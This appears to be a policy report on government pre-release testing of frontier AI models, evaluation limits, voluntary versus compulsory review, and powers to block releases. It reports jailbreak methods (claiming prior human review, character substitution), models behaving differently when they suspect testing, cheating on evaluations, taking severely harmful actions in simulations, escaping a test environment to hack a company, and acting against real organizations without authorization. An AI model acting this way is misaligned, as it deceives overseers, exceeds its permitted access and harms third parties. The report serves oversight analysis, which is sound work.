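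CAISI's work with Anthropic showed that a user could get past safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic patched both weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

In all these cases, the testers gave the developer a list of specific faults to fix. Officials also learn from the tests. According to NIST, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government who regularly give feedback on the evaluations.

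Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported its findings privately.

Most of the assessments CAISI publishes under its own name are of Chinese models that are already available. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on July 8. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* puts the model's hacking ability at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Officials can use such comparisons to estimate how long an ability takes to become available to anyone who can download a model. AISI used its own tests to estimate this delay at four to seven months for recent open models.

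### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Suppose a model can take over a certain network in one attempt out of ten. A tester who made ten attempts would have a 35% chance of seeing them all fail, and would then report that the model had not managed the attack. An attacker who made a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

The same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic then released the model to what it described as hundreds of millions of people. If one in 10,000 of 200 million users spent an hour trying to break the safeguards, that would add 20,000 hours of attempts. In February, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems of the time. Anthropic predicted in its June 12 statement that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.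 It planned to detect misuse after launch, and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to do so.

The tests of Fable 5 still provided useful evidence. They indicated that a universal jailbreak would be hard to find, and the method that Amazon's researchers discovered was a narrow one. A report that only says "jailbroken" or "not jailbroken" loses this distinction. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

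- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily others can get hold of it.

Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things in Anthropic's own tests. If government testers used a scale like this, officials could justify treating a minor bypass differently from a serious one. But the companies drafting the scale benefit from low scores, so a government would want to check the scoring independently.

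People also learn to get more out of a model after its release. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and it expects that more tokens would have raised the score further. On its shorter hacking tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens and gives the model simple tools, to keep results comparable over several years. It acknowledges that this setup understates what models can do. A well-funded attacker would use more tokens and better software around the model.

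Some tests have also become too easy. AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In February, it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then solved the six longest tasks in every attempt, even with the token limit, so the test could no longer show how difficult a task the model could handle.

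A high score may also come from training on the benchmark itself. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, told Axios that companies may be doing this if every model scores 95%. Models can also cheat during the test, and AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. These shortcuts can lead a reviewer to restrict a model for capabilities it doesn't have.

The model that testers examine may differ from the one that customers use. Anthropic ran its expert biology and chemistry trials on an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5. It expected the final model to have similar abilities but did not compare the two directly. Two days after launch, it changed how a Fable 5 safeguard that restricts help with developing rival AI models worked. Later versions may also get less outside testing. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release, according to eWeek's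 *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In one set of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. A later version could also get worse by that much, and a review of the earlier version would not detect it.

Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. If a model then behaves more carefully, the results may not show how it acts when working for customers. Anthropic saw more of this suspicion in Mythos 5 than in earlier models, and the model did not always express it in writing. The company thought it unlikely that this had significantly undermined its conclusions, partly because it had seen little new cause for concern in the model's everyday internal use, but it expects the problem to grow. The problem affects tests of conduct most. A model that breaks into a network has shown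 that it is able to, even if it suspected a test, but good behavior is much less informative if the model knew what the testers wanted to see.

A test can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their safety. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organizations without authorization. Investigators found no real-world harm in the AISI case, but Anthropic paused some outside cyber testing afterward. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests. On this view, testers should start during training and work in more secure environments.

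### A worked example of test errors

Suppose that developers submit 100 models and that 5 of them are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, the results would look like this:

| | 5 dangerous models | 95 safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 9.5 |
| Cleared | 1 | 85.5 |

Only about 30% of the models the test flags are dangerous, even though it is right about most models, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. A cleared model has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, down from 5% before the test, but for every 100 models tested, about one dangerous model still gets through.

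If the result only informs the government, all 100 models are released and officials get 13 or 14 warnings. Ball and Frazier describe how CAISI could pass a warning about hacking to CISA, whose director would decide whether a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, CISA could draw on a federal response fund to help public bodies and companies find weaknesses and protect their networks. About ten of the warnings would be false alarms, but a hospital that had repaired its systems in response would still be better protected against other attackers. The missed model would launch without a warning, just as it would without a review. The review would make things worse only if people relied on the clearance and took less care.

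If the result blocks release, the government stops four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones. It holds about 2.4 safe models for each dangerous one, so blocking is worthwhile if stopping a dangerous model prevents more than about 2.4 times the loss from holding a safe one. This condition is easy to meet if the dangerous models could cause a catastrophe and the hold lasts a few weeks, but much harder if holds are permanent and the dangerous models only make existing attacks slightly cheaper. In either case, the dangerous model that the test missed is released with the government's approval.

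A second test of the flagged models would reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its mistakes were unrelated, it would again flag an average of 3.2 of the 4 dangerous models and only about one of the safe ones. About 77% of the models that failed both tests would be dangerous. But the government would release an average of 1.8 dangerous models instead of one. In practice, two teams using similar methods would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second test would help less than this.

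Nobody knows the true rates. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, about 7% of flagged models would be. Testers cannot easily measure their catch rate, because they would need a set of models already known to be dangerous. The catch rate might also depend on what officials do with the results. If the threat of a block led developers to share less, and the test then caught 60% of dangerous models instead of 80%, the government would stop only three of five dangerous models.

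### What CAISI can afford to test

CAISI has a budget of about $15 million this year, according to Transformer, with $10 million from Congress's regular funding. The rest is half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing technology. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. CAISI had still completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, while AISI reported research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years. These counts are a poor measure of depth, since an evaluation could be a quick benchmark run or weeks of expert work.

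CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But it has had trouble keeping its leaders. In April, the White House removed its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days.

Good tests are becoming expensive. Ten attempts by a single model at The Last Ones can use a billion tokens. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark using serious, unpublished flaws. Canal said the company would have to buy information about each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 20 flaws for a benchmark would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 7% to 13% of CAISI's annual budget. The benchmark's owner would also have to choose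 between reporting the flaws for repair, which would eventually spoil the test, and keeping them secret, which would leave users exposed.

Accounts differ on whether CAISI kept testing models in June. Dean Ball wrote, in a post reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz, that it had been under a stop-work order for most of the Fable 5 episode. But two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it had continued to test models as before, and that account fits the other evidence better. Anthropic trained its new classifier after the shutdown on June 12 and said by June 30 that CAISI had tested it, so CAISI did at least some testing in those weeks. Ball may have meant the pause in public reports, or an order that covered only part of the office's work.

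Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in late June, would raise its funding to $20 million, the most the bill can provide under current House rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that this would let CAISI do its present work "maybe a little bit better". The original draft of the Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million. Sexton wants at least that much each year, and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump's movement, also calls for $100 million. If CAISI did nothing but test 20 models a year, its present budget would allow $750,000 for each, and $100 million would allow $5 million.

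## Voluntary procedures and what keeps them voluntary

CAISI's testers can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. No federal law requires a company to hand over a model, remove its safeguards for testing or answer the testers' questions. On May 5, 2026, the day NIST announced new testing agreements with three companies, Ball and Frazier proposed building a national warning system on this kind of voluntary cooperation. Executive Order 14409, issued four weeks later, also described its framework as voluntary. Whether it is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a developer that declines.

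### The "kick the tires" proposal

Ball and Frazier wanted the government to use powers it already had. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A developer whose model has materially new capabilities gives it to CAISI two or three weeks before general release.
2. CAISI runs objective tests, which it has disclosed publicly, to find out whether the model would expose governments, infrastructure or companies to cyberattacks.
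3. If it would, CAISI immediately tells CISA, the government's civilian cyber-defense agency. Officials there decide whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", the condition that the Homeland Security Act sets for emergency help.
4. If the condition is met, CISA uses the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help public bodies and companies find their weaknesses, hunt for intruders and protect their networks.

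Under the proposal, no official ever decides whether the developer may launch, and the weeks before release serve only to warn defenders. CAISI, a civilian office, would run public tests, whereas the later executive order relies on a classified benchmark and gives the main decision to the director of the NSA.

The legal condition in the third step is the weakest part. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a strong hacking model would probably meet it, because even a couple dozen criminals with a model like Mythos could do widespread economic harm. But the Act requires a specific incident, and a test result doesn't show who will attack what, or when. The Act also leaves the declaration to the Secretary of Homeland Security, not to CISA's director as Ball and Frazier write, and allows it only if other resources are likely to be insufficient. A cautious Secretary might wait for the first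 attack instead of acting on the test result.

The fund is also small. The 2021 infrastructure law gave it $100 million over five years, or less than $17,000 for each of the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals if nobody else received anything. The money could pay for emergency work on a few exposed systems but not for general repairs.

### Why developers would agree

Most of the reasons Ball and Frazier give for developers to take part concern blame. No developer wants the headline "AI Lab Bypasses Federal Testing; Cyberattacks Proliferate". Ball and Frazier imagine a company releasing a model with notable hacking capabilities days before the November elections. Politicians could then allege that hackers had used it against election systems, and the company would find this hard to refute. A short test with a fixed end also suits developers better than mandatory review, and taking part may help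 them avoid mandatory review.

The largest developers' behavior mostly fits this argument. By May, five of them had agreements with CAISI, and OpenAI said within days of the June order that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). These companies have well-known names and investors to reassure, while a small, little-known developer has less reputation to lose.

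Blame also works only if people know who skipped the test. CAISI has mostly left companies to disclose its work on American models, so a developer could skip testing without the public noticing. After an attack, investigators might also be unable to tell which model the attackers used.

The last reason is in some tension with the rest of the article, because developers who cooperate to avoid compulsion must believe that somebody could compel them. Ball and Frazier argue that the president probably could not, and Congress had passed no law that would. A developer that agreed with their legal analysis would have had less reason to cooperate.

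### What the president can compel

Ball and Frazier consider three laws that a president might use to make testing compulsory. They focus on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed so that the government could get supplies in an emergency. Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts necessary for national defense. Title III provides loan guarantees and grants for producing critical goods. Title VII contains various supporting powers, including one to gather information from companies, which officials mainly use to look for weak points in supply chains. Ball and Frazier conclude that compulsory disclosure of a model does not fit neatly under any of them.

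Their conclusion is probably right, but the government would have some arguments against it. It could try to use Title I to order access to a model as a service needed for defense, but it would have to connect the order to a particular defense need, and a contract to use a model does not obviously include a version without safeguards. President Biden's 2023 order used Title VII to require developers to report the results of their own safety tests. Trump rescinded the order before any court had ruled on that use of the Act. A report is information in the ordinary sense, but a working model that officials can attack for weeks is more than that, so the Act supports a duty to report test results better than a duty to submit models.

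Ball and Frazier dismiss the other two laws in one sentence, saying that using them would require stretched interpretations. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies to threats from abroad and to transactions in which foreigners have an interest, so it is a poor basis for testing a model that an American company plans to sell to Americans. The Communications Act of 1934 gives the president emergency control over communications facilities in war or under threat of war, but an AI model is not a communications facility.

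They did not discuss export-control law, which the Commerce Department used 38 days later to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Even without a power to order tests, an official who can take away a company's main product can ask for a test and expect the company to agree. A developer can therefore learn little about the risk of refusing a test from the limits on the president's power to compel one.

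### Access by agreement in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has relied on voluntary access since its creation in 2023. At a summit at Bletchley Park that November, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release, but Parliament gave the institute no power to demand access. Developers were slow to provide it at first, and in April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have allowed anything close to pre-release testing.

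Access later improved, and AISI got Mythos Preview before its release, probably in part because it had become useful to the companies by finding flaws they could fix. But being useful doesn't entitle AISI to the next model. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 before release, AISI had no power to require access.

British ministers have so far resisted changing this. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that AI minister Kanishka Narayan told the Labour Party conference in September he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centers to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Even if he is right, his argument applies only to models built in Britain. AISI mostly tests models built elsewhere, and British hospitals and banks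 need to prepare for those too.

The British arrangement comes closer to real consent than the American one because AISI has no power to punish anyone. The drawback is that the government sees only what companies choose to show it.

### The charge of de facto licensing

When Trump signed the June order, Dean Ball argued that its voluntary program was really an involuntary licensing regime. Ball (2026) then explained the problem in *Leviathan Waking* with a story about a country that does not license drugs. A company there has a cancer drug that is lethal at slightly too high a dose. The government offers a voluntary safety review, and the company takes "voluntary" literally and starts selling the drug without one. A few patients end up in the hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, the country has gone from almost no regulation to extremely strict regulation.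 On June 26, in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that events had proved him right about the program.

In the Fable 5 case, by contrast, Anthropic had not skipped the government's tests. The company says officials helped attack the model's safeguards before launch. But it apparently refused a later request. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. Ball cautions that it was unclear how specific officials had been with Anthropic, or why the company did not comply.

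If the official's account is accurate, other developers could conclude that taking part in tests does not protect a model and that refusing a request can lead to an order.

OpenAI received its own request less than two weeks after the shutdown. Sam Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to release GPT-5.6 widely as soon as possible, according to The Information. In public, he called the preview "bad news". Yet Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI justified the preview as "the strongest path to broader availability". It may also have wanted to keep the government's goodwill for other reasons, but this explanation makes most sense if OpenAI did not feel free to launch immediately and expected that refusing the request would delay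 the model even longer.

It was similarly unclear how much control the government had over the choice of customers. OpenAI said that it sent names to officials and received feedback, which could mean anything from advice to a veto. It also said that the government had approved the first users. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the wider arrangement a "backdoor licensing regime".

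Adam Conner makes the most developed version of the charge for the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the government's actions together gave it control over the standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. He treats the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model. He also thinks OpenAI had learned from an earlier dispute, since it signed a Pentagon contract for classified work one day after the government acted against Anthropic over the terms of a similar one.

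The administration rejects this description. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official said that all testing and meetings were voluntary and cited the order's clause on licensing. This is largely right as an account of the law, since OpenAI was under no legal order to wait.

The claim that review is voluntary is less convincing as an account of practice. Another source told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and added, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber." Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. It sounds like a policy for all such models rather than one company's choice.

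The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic is stronger evidence because it puts a penalty in writing, at least for that company. DW reported that the letter's conditions extend to future models, so Anthropic could lose two existing products for refusing to cooperate over a new one.

A developer that has received no threat may still feel unable to decline. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* notes that the government helps choose the trusted partners, which makes participation a competitive advantage, and that a developer must approach officials to learn whether the classified benchmark covers its model. The essay also considers that companies might ignore the framework if nothing forces them to join. These incentives to join are weaker evidence of licensing than the letter, because a company can give up a benefit and still launch.

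The charge fits what happened to two companies in June. It is harder to assess for the period since August, when the White House completed a framework that outsiders cannot read.

### Five conditions for a voluntary review

A developer's agreement is voluntary if the developer could have refused and lost only the benefits of the review. The events of June suggest five conditions for this.

Companies should be able to decline review without penalty. A promise to that effect would have to bind every department that could retaliate, not just the testers, because other parts of the government control exports and award contracts. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. One way to check whether the promise has been kept is to ask whether officials would have treated a participating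 company the same way on the same evidence.

A company cannot meaningfully agree to terms it has not seen. In September, Stan reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the August framework. Without the text, a developer may not know which requests are part of the framework and which are separate demands.

**A right to withdraw.** The order describes how a developer can enter the process but includes no procedure for leaving it. A developer should be able to end the government's access at any time, have the testers delete their copies of the model, and launch it. The government should still keep what the testers have already learned about other people's systems. If the model has found a flaw in hospital software, for example, CISA needs to know about it even if the developer withdraws.

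**Protection of shared material.** The order promises safeguards for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service warns that participants may face more probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that storing such details in federal systems could attract hackers. Ball and Frazier want CISA to protect information about models as carefully as it protects reports from private security researchers. The order also mentions limits on use. The terms should specify whether officials may use a model submitted for testing to attack foreign networks, or use the test results to build a case against its developer.

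The body that tests models should be separate from those who can punish developers, as in aviation safety reporting. In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking pilots to report their own mistakes and other hazards, but many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports the following year. It removes identifying details, and FAA rules bar the use of the reports to punish pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Frontier developers would be harder to anonymize because there are so few of them, but a rule against using test results to punish them would still help.

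CAISI is in the same department as the office that administers export controls. Sexton counts this as an advantage if CAISI becomes a regulator, because the two could work together, but it is a drawback for a voluntary tester. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that CAISI lead the evaluations instead of intelligence and cyber-defense agencies, and that Congress define each agency's role by law. That would reduce the NSA's role. But the tests would still take place in the department that shut down Fable 5, and CAISI could pass on what it learned to its own Secretary unless the law also limited this.

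### Whether a worried government could keep to them

A government could easily publish its terms, let developers withdraw, and protect the information they share. The other two conditions are much harder to meet because they require officials to hold back when they are alarmed. If testers found that a model could shut down a power grid and its developer planned to launch it the next day, no responsible government would let the testers keep quiet. Even the aviation system makes an exception for accidents and crimes.

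Officials may also treat a refusal as a warning sign without wanting to punish anyone. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and that the developers of all 5 decline testing, along with the developers of 15 safe models. A quarter of the untested models are then dangerous, compared with 5% of all models. Officials could reasonably watch those 20 developers more closely. Some of the 15 with safe models would then submit their next model to avoid the attention.

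A government can promise to act against a developer that declines review only on evidence that its model is dangerous, and to apply the same standard to participants. It cannot promise never to act, because it may have a real security concern. Outsiders could check the narrower promise only if officials gave their reasons. Anthropic says the June letter gave no details of the concern, so nobody outside the government could tell whether officials were responding to a danger, a refusal or an earlier dispute. Conner allows that the action may have been legitimate, but he sees little reason to give this administration the benefit of the doubt.

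Another option is to ask developers for less. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. It focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Londoño (2026) considers it a positive step in many ways but one that leaves other questions unanswered, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. A company can make such a promise without giving officials a model, but audits and internal controls do not by themselves give defenders early access. The companies signed after a roundtable with the president, three months after the shutdown, so it is hard to know how free they felt to refuse.

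### The case for compulsory review

If strong security concerns make a purely voluntary review unstable, a government could require every covered developer to take part. Roll Call reported that the administration considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea.

The main argument for making review mandatory is that developers can otherwise withdraw at any time. Sexton says the country would never tolerate this in other sectors that could threaten public safety. The developers most likely to withdraw are those that expect a bad result or are rushing to catch up with a rival, so a voluntary review is weakest where the government most needs it. A record of good cooperation does not solve this, because a single dangerous model from an uncooperative company could cause serious harm.

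Voluntary review also penalizes careful companies. If one developer waits 30 days for testing and its rival does not, the rival can win its customers. A developer might want the review but be unable to absorb that loss. A duty that applied equally to all developers would make its rivals wait too, which helps explain why some developers ask for legislation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a legislative proposal on testing frontier models that the company intended to support with substantial funding. But Anthropic can afford compliance more easily than a startup can, so its support does not prove that the rules would be fair.

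An equal duty would also leave less room for favoritism. When testing depends on requests, officials choose which companies to approach, what to ask for and how hard to press. Under a statute, they would have to examine every model above the threshold. Sexton's comparison of GPT-5.5 with Fable 5 is relevant because a company treated more harshly than an equally capable rival could point to a rule that officials had broken.

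Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* agrees that the June actions created a de facto licensing scheme, although the group favors compulsory rules. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called on Congress to mandate the order's provisions on benchmarking and early government access, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants to go further with a bill that would have the Energy Department run compulsory evaluations.

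The proposals cover different models and give the government different powers:

| Proposal | Models covered | Must developers take part? | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Frazier | Models with materially new capabilities | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | No | Not under the order |
| Carson | The order's coverage, if Congress made it mandatory unchanged | Yes | Carson did not specify |
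| Hawley's bill | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes, if the developer does not take part |
| Third Way | Frontier models for release in the United States, defined by training volume and capability | Yes | Yes, if the model fails |

Third Way's proposal has the broadest coverage in one respect, because it includes foreign developers that want to release a model in the United States. The government could enforce this against a Chinese company that sells access to a closed model, but it could hardly do so against one that publishes its weights abroad.

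A duty to take part is different from a power to refuse a release. Mingdong He makes a similar distinction in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *He on a Hohfeldian Analysis of AI Governance* (2026). Some rules impose a definite duty, which a company can meet by doing what they require. Licensing instead gives officials a power to change a company's legal position even if it has done nothing wrong. He argues that such powers are hard to limit through legal texts and attract interests that want to capture them. In June, American developers had no duty to submit their models but could still lose the right to sell them.

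The main weakness of the argument that mandatory testing would prevent favoritism is that the Commerce Department would keep its export controls. Anthropic had already let the government test Fable 5, so a duty to do so would have changed little, and the department could still have used those controls against one company. To get equal treatment, Congress would have to limit those powers as well as require tests.

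Requiring review by law could also lead developers to cooperate less fully. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered their own staff to help the government's testers. A company that takes part only because the law requires it may send the model and nothing else. Congress could reduce this problem by setting a minimum that every covered developer must provide, such as the final model, a version without safeguards and enough computing power to test both. Developers could then agree with testers to provide more, but would not be legally required to.

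## Limits on the power to block

Even if Congress made every developer submit its models for testing, it would still have to decide what officials may do with a bad result. Congress could let them stop a developer from training a model, block the release of a finished one, or order the withdrawal of one already in use. It could grant any of these powers without the others.

### Development, release and withdrawal

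Officials know most about a model that is already in use, because they can study real incidents as well as tests. But withdrawing it also does the most immediate damage, because many companies build products on hosted models, which run on the developer's computers and are accessed over the internet. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a legal-software company that used Anthropic's models, told a court that losing them in June was eroding its viability as a business. Blocking a model before release takes away nothing that customers already depend on, and testers still have a finished model to examine.

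A government that blocks development has much less evidence than one that blocks release, because before training there is no model to test and officials would be acting on a forecast of what it might do. Blocking development might also hinder people who make models safer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that export controls on a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could bar some of the researchers a company needs to fix the model.

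Many people who accept a government power to block releases therefore do not extend it to training. Rozenshtein quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants the government to be able "to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Rasser and Sexton also want reviews that can restrict a release, and do not ask for a power to forbid training. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give a constitutional reason for caution. They expect courts to accept a licensing procedure for releases, but warn that an outright ban on development would come close to the kind of censorship that American courts almost never allow.

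The main argument for extending the power to block to earlier stages is that a model can do harm before its developer releases it. Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that OpenAI's models had escaped a controlled environment when they hacked Hugging Face in July. A power to block only releases would not have helped. Officials could address such dangers without ending research, for example by ordering a developer to cut a model's internet access or limit which employees may use it.

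Denying the government any power over models after they are trained could also make development bans more likely. Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if the Supreme Court ruled that officials could not control how people use a language model once it exists, the government would respond by preventing developers from training sufficiently advanced models. He predicts this response without endorsing it.

### Five systems compared

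Executive Order 14409 has the weakest provisions. In the text the White House published, clause 3(c) bars reading Section 3 as authority for licensing the development or release of models. Officials who want to stop a model must rely on another law, as they did in June.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced on July 23 by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the government act after something has gone wrong. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, could order a shutdown or a lesser measure after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage by acting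 in a way its developer did not intend.

The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's July incident began in a safety test, so the company could argue that the bill would not cover it. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left.

Another part of the wording could exempt new models. A company falls under the bill only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a particular model, the bill would not cover any model in the year of its launch. If it means the company's AI systems in general, the bill would cover the largest developers.

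In the European Union, a developer can release a general-purpose model without permission, but the European Commission's AI Office can object afterward. The AI Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, although the developer may have to notify the Commission during training. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the voluntary Code of Practice, in which they promise to assess a model's most serious risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable, and send the AI Office a report, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

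The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must state its grounds and, unless the matter is urgent, give the company at least ten working days to respond. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

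China makes the decision before launch. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The company submits its material to a provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which tests the model before the national office registers it. The technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Much of the standard concerns political and other forbidden content.

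Although this is called a filing, not a license, the company cannot lawfully launch until officials complete it. Regulators can also order the company to suspend the service after launch. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would allow the government to intervene earliest. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", though developers would not need approval in advance. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, such an order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its answers. Willful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

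The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that number but not lower it, so the Secretary would have no power over a dangerous model trained with fewer operations.

| System | Development | Release | After release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, Section 3 | No power to stop it | No power to stop it | No power to withdraw the model | The developer may launch |
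| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Little or no power | Little or no power | Shutdown or lesser measures after an incident | The developer may launch |
| EU AI Act | No power to stop training | The developer reports but needs no approval | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The developer may launch |
| China's measures | Exempt if the public has no access | Public launch waits for assessment and filing | Suspension | The service stays off the public market |
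| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Emergency order | Emergency order | Emergency order | The developer may continue |

China's system gives officials the most control over ordinary launches, because a service stays off the market if they do nothing. The FRONTIER Act gives officials power over more stages, but to use it they must act and justify what they do.

Neither bill had left committee by late summer. In late August, PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed H.R. 9917 as in committee. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed H.R. 9925 as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the science committee.

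### What would limit the power

A power to block needs a stated threshold of harm, or officials can use it against any model that worries them. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, serious misconduct without human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A court could apply this definition, but the bill does not specify how likely the harm must be, so it is unclear whether a 1% chance of a thousand deaths would count.

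The AI Kill Switch Act avoids that uncertainty by applying only after an incident. Officials can prove an incident more easily than a forecast, but by then people may have died.

A threshold could also depend on how much a model adds to existing dangers, which Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* calls incremental risk. This would stop officials from blocking a model for abilities that attackers can already get elsewhere. But a series of models could each add a little danger without any of them exceeding the threshold.

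Written reasons let a developer correct the problem and let a judge check whether officials had evidence. They can also help the government defend its decision in court. When two freight railroads challenged emergency cybersecurity directives from the Transportation Security Administration, an appeals court upheld the directives using only the information in them. The court did not rely on the classified material the agency had submitted, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. An agency that explains its decision publicly may therefore be able to win without revealing secrets.

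Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes limiting a review to five outcomes, each with a written rationale. Officials could let a release proceed, attach conditions, limit deployment, delay the release for a fixed time to get more evidence, or restrict it under a law they identify. That would rule out informal requests to wait that have no legal basis or end date.

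Time limits matter most when officials must act on little information. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, but it would lapse within 45 days. A final order would need a full written finding and would last 90 days. Together, the two orders could block a model for 135 days, or 88% of the 153 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. The Secretary could also renew the final order any number of times with a new finding.

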